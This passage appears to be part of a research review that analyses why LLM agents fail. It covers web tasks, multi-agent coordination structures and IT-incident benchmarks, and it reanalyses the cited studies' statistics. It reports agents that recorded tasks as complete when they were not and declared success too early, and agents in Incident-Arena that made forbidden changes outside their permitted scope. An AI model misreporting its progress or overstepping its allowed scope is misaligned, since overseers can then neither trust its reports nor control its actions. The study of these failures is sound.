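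Gan and colleagues' experiment with written directions weakly supports the same conclusion. With directions, the agent completed four more tasks on the shop's administration pages, where the route is stable, and two fewer on the map, where a partial hint could send it to the wrong place. It completed twenty tasks only when it had directions, and its average number of actions on these fell from 15 to 9. This drop is not strong evidence that the directions saved the agent from wandering, because the agent had by definition failed these tasks without directions, and failed runs often continue until the agent runs out of actions.

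*WebXSkill* (2026) describes an agent that reuses stored procedures, called skills. These ran without error 96 percent of the time on WebArena's shopping site but only 52 percent of the time on its content management site, which has the most complex structure. The most common error on the second site was a final click, meant to close a menu, that landed on something that couldn't be clicked. Four in five of the affected tasks still succeeded, so counting failed steps would exaggerate how much the site affects the agent's results.

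How the agent sees the page also determines which errors it can make. *Fara-1.5* (2026), for example, has a separate error type for an agent that identifies the right target but gives coordinates that miss it. In Gan and colleagues' study, the agent selected elements by number from a simplified version of the page, so it couldn't make this error, but it could still choose the wrong element or write an invalid command. In one run, it had found the requested driving time by its fourth step but then failed to submit the answer in a valid format.

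### Long pages and repeated steps

Web pages contain menus, advertisements and other text unrelated to the task. An agent that can't retain all of this text will probably lose track of what it has seen and go back over it. Lu and colleagues give the example of an oversized HTML file causing an agent to lose part of its conversation. In Gan and colleagues' audit, scrolling back and forth, repeated actions, repeated searches and navigation loops account for 44 of the 102 failures, or 43 percent. These failures occurred even though the agent's memory included its five most recent actions.

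Agents also repeat steps in coding tasks. HyperAgent often did so when repairing software, and ChatDev did so in nearly every run with Qwen2.5-Coder. Repeated scrolling, however, seems specific to the web. Software repair traces can also be longer than web traces. In TRAIL, repair traces average about 617,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 287,000 for web research when measured with the same tokenizer, although the longest single trace comes from web research.

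Allowing the agent more steps doesn't reliably help. With memory but no written directions, GPT-5.5 completed 58 tasks when it had 15 actions and 57 when it had 25. Gan and colleagues caution against comparing the two budgets directly, and they ran each task only once per setting. Still, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in TaskWeaver, whose success rate rose quickly between the third and tenth rounds and hardly at all after that. Detecting the loop and forcing a change of plan would probably help such agents more than raising the limit.

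### Answers without a test suite

A programmer can run tests before submitting a repair, but an agent that looks up a fact usually has no comparable check, so one would expect more premature and unchecked answers on the web. Such answers are common there. In *GTA*, agents stopped early in 40 of the 100 failed tasks. At least 30 of these also failed to reach all the required pages, and both labels may often describe the same mistake. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) describes agents that answered from a title or nearby text without opening the video, song, image or document they were asked about. Gan and colleagues attribute 16 of 102 failures to premature answers or unsupported guesses.

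An agent's own account of its progress is a poor substitute for a test. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent recorded in its memory that the task was 100 percent complete. Reviewers checked 40 failed runs in which the agent had used up all its actions and found that none had met every requirement at any point. On average, these runs had got 56 percent of the way through the task.

It is much less clear whether such failures are more common on the web than in programming. Incorrect verification was one of HyperAgent's two main failures on SWE-bench Lite, and verification made up 61 percent of MetaGPT's labels with Qwen2.5-Coder on ordinary programming tasks. Both are far above the 16 percent in Gan and colleagues' audit, although the taxonomies differ and a MAST trace can have several labels. A test suite prevents unchecked answers only if the agent has access to it and runs it. Some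 web tasks also let the agent check its work. When one task asked for a February sales report, GPT-5.5 entered the right dates but stopped without running the report, though it could have seen from the page that there was no report yet.

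## Experiments that change only how the agents are coordinated

The frameworks compared so far differ in more than coordination. Researchers can isolate the effect of coordination only by keeping the model, tools and tasks the same while changing which agents exist, which agents send messages to which others, and how their outputs are combined into one answer. Three studies come close to doing this.

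### What the experiments hold fixed

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had agents forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The answers became known only after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Every coordination structure used Claude Opus 4.6, the same prompt template and the same tools, which gave each market's description and price history. Web search was off, and only the instructions for each role changed with the structure.

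Total computation did vary, from about 15,000 tokens per question to 55,000, because agents that read each other's work use more text. A better score may therefore come from more computation. (The paper also describes a guard that ends a run at 12,000 tokens and reports that no run triggered it. Since every structure used more than that on average, this can't be right.)

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, combined five agent structures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. One model was unavailable for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. The task prompts and tools stayed the same. The computing budget was also meant to be equal, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. But teams with a central agent succeeded about as often as single agents (46 versus 47 percent) and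 only a third as often per thousand tokens. So unless these figures count different kinds of tokens, the teams used about three times as many tokens, despite the intended equal budget.

*MAESTRO* covers 12 systems built with four frameworks. Its most nearly controlled comparison runs three of the systems, all built with LangGraph, on the same questions with six of the lighter Gemini and GPT models. CRAG retrieves documents, grades them and answers. Plan-and-Execute writes a plan, carries out a step and revises the plan. LATS searches through a tree of possible solutions. CRAG has five agents and two tools, while the others each have three agents and one tool, so the systems differ in size as well as structure.

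### Averaging and forced agreement

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five structures:

- In the ensemble, three agents answer separately and the system averages their probabilities.
- In the debate, three agents read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds.
- In the orchestrator structure, a planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their answers.
- In the pipeline, a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in that order.
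- In the consensus structure, three agents revise until they are within 5 percentage points of each other or have used three rounds.

They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. The score has three parts:

$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

UNC depends only on the questions. REL is the calibration error, which is high if, for example, events forecast at 70 percent happen half the time. RES measures how well the forecasts separate questions that turn out yes from those that turn out no. A structure's failure signature is its combination of REL and RES.

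| Structure | Brier score | REL (lower is better) | RES (higher is better) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 |

The market's own prices scored 0.152, so no structure beat the bettors.

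The differences are small and uncertain. None of the ten paired comparisons between structures was significant at the 5 percent level, and the smallest p-value was 0.075. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would confirm that consensus is worse than the others, and that most other comparisons would need between 1,100 and 2,500. These estimates assume that the true gaps are as large as the measured ones. If the true gaps are half that size, the study would need four times as many questions.

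The ensemble and the consensus structure are the fairest pair to compare, because both have three agents and use almost the same number of tokens. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the ensemble to do well. If $n$ agents forecast $p_1, \dots, p_n$, their average is $\bar{p}$ and the outcome is $y$, then

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

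The squared error of the average forecast equals the agents' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Averaging is therefore at least as good, in expectation, as picking one agent at random, and it helps most when the agents disagree. If three agents forecast 40, 60 and 80 percent for an event that then happens, their average squared error is 0.187, but the squared error of the average forecast is 0.160. Agents that have to agree first lose this benefit, and they may settle on a bad value. If all three move to 40 percent, the squared error is 0.360.

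This happened on a question about whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive an Oscar nomination. The consensus agents converged on 35 percent, while the other four structures gave her 83 to 87 percent. She was nominated. On a question about the oil price in April, the ensemble forecast 58 percent, the debate 12 percent and the consensus structure 15 percent, and the answer was yes.

By my calculation, these two questions account for about two fifths of the gap between consensus and ensemble, and the oil question alone accounts for more than half of the gap between debate and ensemble. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose the two questions because the structures disagreed most on them, so they illustrate how forced agreement can go wrong but not how often it does.

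The pipeline showed a different weakness on a football bet about which no agent had useful information. Its forecaster received a thin analysis from the earlier agents and answered 25 percent, while the other four structures answered 50 percent. The outcome was yes. The pipeline still had the best score overall, perhaps helped by using the most tokens.

Independent agents did much worse in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where they were usually the worst kind of team. This is probably because the system joins the three outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the answer. Predicting failures therefore requires knowing how a system combines its agents' answers as well as whether the agents work independently.

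### A central agent as a checker

A central agent can compare the workers' results before combining them. Kim and colleagues estimate from the traces how much extra work coordination failures cause, relative to a single agent. This error amplification factor is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. It is 7.8 for decentralized teams, in which the agents debate as equals, and 5.1 for hybrid teams, which have a central agent but also allow some direct exchange between workers.

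The average success rates imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as many tasks as single agents, and centralized teams 1.01 times as many, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents already failed 53 percent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as many. The amplification factor also had no significant link with success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination. This is weak evidence against the factor, because they give each structure one fixed value per measure, and data on five structures can't separate the effects of that many measures.

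The same study breaks errors down by type. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Error type | Baseline | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | – |
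| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

Centralized teams left out the least in these data, although one might expect a central agent to lose detail when it summarises the workers' findings. Kim and colleagues report a 66.8 percent reduction in omissions, measured from the top of the baseline range. Measured from the bottom, it would be 47 percent. Hybrid teams had far more coordination failures, which fits their more complicated exchanges. Independent agents had none only because they never communicate.

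If checking by the central agent is what prevents errors, a strong model should be most useful in that position. Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on web research. In all three model families, a weak central agent with strong workers did better than the reverse, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Each gap could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that the checker matters most. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment, the orchestrator had the second-worst calibration of the five, although they had expected its final step to improve calibration.

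A checker can do harm by rejecting correct work. *MAESTRO* describes runs of Plan-and-Execute in which the executor found the right answer and the agent that revises the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. A simple model shows when a check is worth having. Let $a$ be the probability that a result is right before the check. The checker catches a fraction $c$ of wrong results, which the agents then repair, and spoils a fraction $f$ of right ones. The probability of a right result afterwards is

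$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,c$$

The check helps only if $c/f > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of results that are right before the check, $c$ is the probability that the checker catches a wrong result, and $f$ is the probability that it spoils a right one. When half of the results are right, $c$ only has to be larger than $f$. When 90 percent are right, $c$ has to be more than nine times as large. A checker that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one.

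Plan-and-Execute averaged 48.3 percent accuracy, compared with 70.6 percent for CRAG. Rejected answers probably explain little of Plan-and-Execute's low accuracy, because timeouts make up less than 2 percent of all the failures in *MAESTRO*.

### The best structure depends on the task

These are the average success rates in Kim and colleagues' experiments. I calculated some of them from the published changes relative to a single agent. A dash marks a missing figure.

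| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% | – |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
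| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | – | – |

Financial analysis suits a team because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. In one centralized run, the first agent looked up the recipe, the second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Dividing the task added messages and opportunities for mistakes without saving work.

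Kim and colleagues claim that the ranking of structures was stable across tasks, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89 (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). Their success rates don't support this. The correlation between the rankings for finance and PlanCraft is −0.4, and it is 0 if one leaves out the single agent. What does carry over is that independent agents did worst among the teams on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks each, so small gaps there mean little.)

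Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time, as would be expected if checks spoil some good work. The rule fits the results for finance, PlanCraft and software repair, but not Workbench, where the decentralized team did slightly better than the single-agent baseline of 63 percent.

A structure's effect is easier to predict on a familiar benchmark. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best structure for 87 percent of held-out combinations of the same models and benchmarks. But it wrongly picked the hybrid team for all three newer models on web research (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash). Independent agents did worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, but slightly better when both used either Gemini model.

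The effect of coordination structure may vary with the kind of question, even within one set of tasks. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's study, the Brier scores of the best and worst structures differed by 0.121 on economics questions but by 0.012 on sports questions. Each category had about 17 questions, so one unusual question could produce much of that contrast.

These results are all success rates. Kim and colleagues don't give the error types by benchmark, so it is still unknown whether a structure keeps the same mix of failures on different tasks. The success rates published alongside the amplification factors match the average of the first four benchmarks, so the error figures may not cover software repair and command-line tasks.

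### Predicting failures from a design

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov complain that taxonomies such as MAST describe failures precisely but don't predict them. A developer who knows how a system's agents are connected can't tell from MAST which of the 14 modes to expect. The criticism is mostly fair, since the comparisons in MAST-Data rarely isolate the effect of the design. But a design does rule out some failures. For example, agents that never exchange messages can't ignore each other's input.

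To do better, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down a signature for each structure before the experiment. They count three of their five predictions as correct, which seems generous:

| Structure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Moderate calibration error, high discrimination | Correct |
| Debate | Calibration improves and discrimination falls over the rounds | Discrimination was lower than the ensemble's, but calibration was the same |
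| Orchestrator | Low calibration error, moderate discrimination | Wrong on both |
| Pipeline | Both depend on the first agent | Almost any result would fit |
| Consensus | Very low discrimination, low calibration error relative to the agreed value | Discrimination was the lowest, but so was the quality of calibration |

The results support the narrower idea that pressure to agree makes forecasts less informative. But calibration and discrimination are not failure modes that a developer can repair, and the study doesn't label its traces with MAST. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov match only three individual questions to MAST by hand, and the Reinsve question fits no mode well. They have released the traces of all five structures on all 100 questions. Labelling these with MAST would show directly whether each structure has its own failure profile, at least for forecasting. (They also describe MAST's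 failure rates of 41 to 87 percent as rates in production, but Cemri and colleagues measured them on benchmarks.)

*MAESTRO* does publish a failure profile, pooled over all its experiments. The percentages fit a total of 376 failures:

| Failure | Share | Count (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete answer | 47.61% | 179 |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | 104 |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | 60 |
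| Software exception | 6.38% | 24 |
| Timeout | 1.86% | 7 |
| Other | 0.54% | 2 |

About three quarters of the failures were silent, meaning the system finished normally but gave an incomplete or wrong answer. *MAESTRO* attributes the differences in failure type mainly to the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tended to give incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often gave none, and GPT-4o-mini confidently named the wrong fact. Structure predicted cost and the order in which agents acted better than the model did. CRAG cost about a tenth of a cent per task, at most a tenth of what the other two cost, and its sequence of calls was nearly identical across models.

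The boundaries between these failure types depend on the judge. When one system replied that its tools couldn't determine which country a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly came from, the judge GPT-OSS-120B labeled this an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled it a wrong fact. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right. *MAESTRO* shows their disagreement about failure types in a chart and examples, but gives no agreement statistic in its main text. Judges that see only the final response and history can also miss failures altogether. In one case, the system kept producing the correct answer in a review loop that never ended, and such a judge may count this as a success.

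### Prompts and tools as a rival explanation

Many of these differences might come from the agents' instructions and tools, with structure playing a smaller part. In *MAESTRO*, web search raised CRAG's accuracy by a median of 35.7 percent and helped in five out of six cases, but it helped Plan-and-Execute in only a third. CRAG is designed to look things up, so its lead on these questions may partly reflect a good match between the tool and the task. Instructions can also cause failures before any cooperation starts, as with AgentVerse's strict format, described earlier.

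Kim and colleagues' statistical model gives this view only weak support. The base model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explain 36.0 percent of the variation in success on held-out data. Adding the measures of coordination raises this to only 36.3 percent, and the full model reaches 37.3 percent. But a model of this kind could easily miss the effect of a structure that helps on one benchmark and hurts on another, because that effect is small on average. Changes within single benchmarks are also large. With the same task prompts and tools, a central agent raised success on financial analysis from 35 to 63 percent and halved it on PlanCraft. Differences in role instructions would need very large effects to produce both results.

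The much smaller gaps between forecasting structures could more easily be due to wording. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used only one version of each set of role instructions. A sentence allowing the pipeline's forecaster to answer 50 percent when the evidence is thin might have prevented its mistake on the football bet. To separate the effect of wording from that of structure, researchers could test several versions of each structure's instructions on the same questions. If rewording the debate's instructions changed its Brier score by 0.02, the gap of 0.011 between debate and ensemble would not be evidence that debating makes forecasts worse.

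## One agent on IT incidents with three base models

The coordination experiments reorganised the agents without changing the base model, but a study by IBM and UC Berkeley varied the model. One agent, with the same instructions and tools, investigated the same IT incidents using Google's Gemini-3-Flash and two open-weight models, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted a first account in December, and Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave fuller results in February in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*.

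### The agent and its incidents

The incidents come from ITBench, IBM's benchmark for IT automation. They are outages in applications that run on Kubernetes, software that manages a program's many components across machines. Sebin and colleagues labelled 310 traces with MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same experiment, with 35 incidents run three times each. That makes 105 traces per model, which matches Sebin and colleagues' count for Kimi and GPT-OSS, though they have 100 for Gemini.

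The agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. It alternates between reasoning and calling tools for alerts, logs, metrics and recent configuration changes, and it can write Python. It must name the components that caused the incident and separate them from those that were only affected by it. In one incident, a configuration change makes a load generator send far more requests, which overload the entry point to a web shop. The errors appear at the entry point, but the agent should name the configuration and the load generator as the causes.

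The agent only diagnoses the incident from a saved snapshot and can't change anything in the running system. But some of the study's explanations and advice assume an agent that makes repairs.

### The three profiles

Mean recall is the average share of an incident's true root causes that the agent found. The failure percentages in this table are prevalences, and the last row is calculated from other figures.

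| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B | Traces covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% | All |
| Failure modes per trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | Failed |
| Incorrect verification | 66% | 83% | 94% | Failed |
| Incorrect verification | 14% | 43% | 50% | Successful |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 31% | 92% | 94% | Failed for Kimi, unclear for the others |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% | Unclear |
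| Incorrect verification as a share of labels | 25% | 18% | 18% | Failed |

The unclear cases arise because Sebin and colleagues write of "traces" without saying whether they mean only failed ones. This hardly matters for GPT-OSS, since nearly all its runs failed, but it could matter a good deal for Gemini. If the 31 percent covers all of Gemini's runs, half of those runs failed, and every mismatch occurred in a failed run, then 62 percent of the failed runs had a mismatch, which is much closer to Kimi's 92 percent.

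Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated, typically a single bottleneck such as a bad final check, and those of GPT-OSS as a cascade in which one early mistake leads to others. The counts support the contrast but not the word "single", because a failed Gemini run has 2.6 failure modes on average. The average is still two without step repetition, which occurs in 59 percent of these runs. A high count doesn't prove a cascade either, because several labels can describe one mistake. Showing a cascade would require the order in which the faults occurred and some evidence that preventing the first prevents the rest.

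Sebin and colleagues' explanation for lost history, that GPT-OSS loses track of the original alerts as its traces grow longer, is also doubtful. In Jha and colleagues' token counts, GPT-OSS read the least, about 230,000 tokens per run, while Gemini read 5.4 million and lost no history. Codex summarises tool outputs that exceed the model's context limit, so a model with a smaller limit may lose information because the framework condensed it.

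### Why repeated steps do little harm here

Step repetition is the most common mode in MAST's pooled percentages, and over 90 percent of Kimi's successful runs show it. Gemini repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. Sebin and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat enough. The gap is 12 points with a standard error of more than 9, so it could easily be chance. (Jha and colleagues also chart 36 instances for Gemini against 86 for GPT-OSS, but the Gemini count can't cover all its runs, since the percentages imply at least 59.)

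Jha and colleagues found that most of the agent's repeated calls were failed calls sent again without correction. They found no case in which the agent usefully re-examined old data. GPT-OSS repeated about 12 percent of its calls. According to Sebin and colleagues, repetition is often necessary in this work, for instance when an engineer queries a metric again to see whether a repair has taken effect. That is true of engineers, but this agent makes no repairs and reads a snapshot, so the same query returns the same data.

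Repetition is probably harmless here because it wastes steps but destroys no evidence, so an agent with enough steps left can still find the cause. Under a tight step limit, it could make runs fail. A failure mode that occurs in over 90 percent of successful runs can be at most 10 percentage points more common in failed runs, so it is also of little use for telling the two apart.

### Incorrect verification as both fatal and recoverable

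Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models and describe it as fatal. Later in the article, they list it among the recoverable failure modes. They also describe reasoning-action mismatch as both fatal and recoverable.

Some of the confusion goes away if one separates two claims. A mode predicts failure if runs with it fail more often than runs without it. It is fatal if runs with it almost never succeed. Kimi's numbers show how far apart these can be. Neither account defines a successful run, but if success means finding every root cause and other runs score zero, a mean recall of 28.6 percent is 30 successes in 105 runs. The rest is arithmetic:

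| Kimi-K2 runs | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With incorrect verification | 13 | 62 | 17% |
| Without it | 17 | 13 | 57% |

The mode is a strong warning sign, but 13 of the 30 successful runs also had it. For Gemini, Sebin and colleagues report a "52 percent increase" of this mode in failed runs. That figure is in percentage points. The mode appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones, so it was nearly five times as common in failures.

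This association may partly follow from how the label is defined. When an agent checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it, the check was incorrect by definition, but if the diagnosis is right, the judge has to detect the flaw in the same careless check. A judge that can see or infer the outcome will find more incorrect verification in failed runs, even if the agent checks its work the same way every time. Sebin and colleagues don't say what information the judge had or how often its labels matched those of humans. Giving the judge traces with the final diagnosis removed would show how much of the gap remains.

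The list of fatal modes also includes failing to ask for clarification, "especially for Granite/Llama regimes". Neither Granite nor Llama is among the three models, so this entry must be based on other runs.

### Inter-agent misalignment with one agent

These traces record one agent and its tools, so Sebin and colleagues describe inter-agent misalignment as trouble in how agents talk to each other "or the environment". Two of the category's six modes, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, don't literally apply to a single agent. Failing to ask for clarification is also an odd fit, since the prompt gives the agent nobody to ask.

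Two other kinds of misalignment, task derailment and reasoning-action mismatch, can occur with a single agent. Task derailment occurs in about a quarter of Kimi's failed runs, often when a tool returns a small error and the agent starts debugging its own scripts and loses track of the incident. Reasoning-action mismatch often takes the form of a redundant or irrelevant command, and adding or removing other agents wouldn't obviously change that. A high misalignment rate in ITBench is therefore no evidence that teams of these models would cooperate badly. The same was true of the misalignment rate for AG2, with its scripted partner.

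*Ask Your Advisor* examines the effect of adding a second model as an advisor. On SWE-bench, verification failures were common in every set-up. When an external rule decided when the agent should consult its advisor, many real inter-agent failures also appeared, mostly cases of the agent ignoring advice. These inter-agent failures were less prominent in the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench.

### Percentages taken from other systems

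Jha and colleagues print a version of the MAST diagram that gives 44.2 percent for system design, 32.3 for inter-agent misalignment and 23.5 for verification. They describe these percentages as prevalence rates across their own trajectories, but the figures are almost certainly MAST's pooled percentages from its seven frameworks. They match the shares in the third version of the MAST paper and sum to 100, as shares of labels do. They also include labels for withholding information from another agent, although Jha and colleagues' system had only one agent. Incorrect verification accounts for 9.1 percent of all labels in the diagram, while Jha and colleagues' own figures for failed runs imply 18 to 25 percent.

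The comparisons of failed and successful runs in the same appendix appear to be their own. But they use the borrowed figures to argue for a new design, which they say eliminates two categories that account for over two-thirds of observed failures. That share is the sum of 44.2% and 23.5%, and it mostly describes ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. The design may still be good, since its results don't depend on this argument.

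### Whether better models change the profile

MAST's developers conjectured that better base models would not be enough to remove all the failures in the taxonomy. They argued that good systems also need good organisation, because even a group of very capable people can fail badly when it is poorly organised. Sebin and colleagues' description of Gemini suggests a more optimistic view, that stronger models avoid most failure modes and are left mainly with verification failures.

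These views conflict less than they seem to. The conjecture is only that some failures will remain, so one surviving failure mode is enough to make it true. The views disagree mainly over how many failures will remain, and whether a developer should spend effort on organisation or wait for the next model.

The three profiles give some support to the optimistic view. From GPT-OSS to Gemini, the number of failure modes per failed run halves, lost history disappears and reasoning-action mismatch falls by about two thirds. Incorrect verification falls by only 30 percent, so its share of the labels rises from 18 to 25 percent. But failed Gemini runs still have an average of about 1.9 failure modes besides incorrect verification.

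Jha and colleagues' new design is better evidence for the importance of organisation. In EoG (Explanations over Graphs), an ordinary program decides which component to examine next and keeps the record. The model sees the evidence for one component at a time and judges whether it is the origin of the trouble, a symptom or healthy. If a judgement changes, the program sends the model back to the neighbouring components. This table shows recall on the root causes when each incident's result is decided by a majority of three runs:

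| Base model | Original agent | EoG |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.3% | 94.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 88.6% |

The gap between Gemini and GPT-OSS shrinks from 69 points to 6. Describing the procedure in the prompt, without the controlling program, doesn't have the same effect. When Jha and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, its majority recall was 2.9 percent. EoG also builds in expert knowledge about how to investigate incidents, so the whole gain can't be credited to the controller. The MAST charts cover only the original agent, so it is unknown which failures EoG removed.

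GPT-5.1's poor result with the original agent is a reason not to rank the three models by general ability, because their order may hold only for this framework. Zhu and colleagues compared 15 models on seven benchmarks through one shared framework and found that changing the framework can reverse the order of models. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the published scores put GPT-4o ahead of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2 percent to 20.0. In the shared framework, GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7 to 28.7, apparently because it made short, directly usable tool calls, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed the calls or broke their format. On database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points, largely because structured tool calls replaced a text format that had caused parsing failures that looked like a weakness of the model. Zhu and colleagues also report that the models' failure profiles depend on the task.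 *MAESTRO*'s finding that the model largely determines the type of failure therefore shouldn't be generalized beyond the systems it studied.

MAST may also miss much of what better models improve. It has no mode for an arithmetic or logical error, or for falling for a false clue. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, added a category for such failures of a single agent and another for errors that spread from one action to later ones. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives failure types from the traces themselves. On software repair, the dominant types were shallow validation and misread root causes, and only shallow validation has an obvious place in MAST. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, one substantial cause of failure was that the agent never looked at the faulty component, and MAST has no label for this either. A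 stronger model could make far fewer of the errors that MAST leaves out while its MAST profile stayed the same.

### Newer models on incidents

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tested newer models on 59 incidents, each with the same framework. At its launch in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46. These scores look worse than Gemini-3-Flash's recall of 75.5 percent, but the scoring is much stricter:

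$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{precision} & \text{if the agent names every root cause} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Precision is the share of the named components that are root causes. An agent that names the only root cause and two other components has a recall of 100 percent but a score of 33 percent. Unlike recall alone, this scoring penalizes an agent that investigates for too long and starts to blame symptoms or the tool that injected the fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per task and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns.

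The best models now score above 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. The leaderboard doesn't break the failures down by type.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) does so for ten recent models. The agents had to repair live Kubernetes applications within an hour, across 20 tasks and 3,000 runs in all. A run passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair lasted, and the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope. Each failure is counted once, under the first class that applies in a fixed order. The table leaves out a small "other" class, and its last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

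| Model | Passed | Never declared finished | Forbidden change | Cause or damage left | Repair didn't last | Declared too early | Too early, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 32% | 9% | 14% | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 13% | 20% | 8% | 24% | 32% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 5% | 25% | 5% | 24% | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 27% | 10% | 11% | 26% | 25% | 15% |
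| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 6% | 12% | 19% | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 16% | 29% | 5% | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 8% | 28% | 12% | 32% | 19% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 6% | 30% | 8% | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 7% | 31% | 7% | 33% | 22% | 16% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 36% | 19% | 4% | 25% | 14% | 10% |

The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, fail differently. The distance between their failure profiles is 0.24, while chance alone would produce about 0.10. Astra more often runs out of time, and Opus more often changes something it shouldn't. They also fail on different tasks. Astra passed every run of one task that Opus always failed, and Opus passed 87 percent of its runs on another that Astra always failed.

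Most of the models ran in their own developer's framework, so Fu and colleagues attribute these profiles to the pairs of model and framework. Some failures were caused by neither, as when Muse Spark failed to finish, often because its provider didn't supply enough capacity. The paper's breakdown also covers 1,948 failures while its pass rates imply 1,861, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

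The last column bears on the dispute. Forbidden changes ended about 23 percent of all runs with Grok 4.7 but only 4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Declaring success too early ended between 10 and 19 percent of runs with each model, with no clear fall as the models get better. This fits the view that stronger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds but keep making errors of verification. But the order in which the classes are applied could produce the same pattern. A run that makes a forbidden change and also stops too early counts only as a forbidden change, so when a model avoids forbidden changes, some of its runs count as stopping too early instead. Counting every class that applies to each run, separately for each model, would settle this.

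More reasoning didn't help much either. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance.

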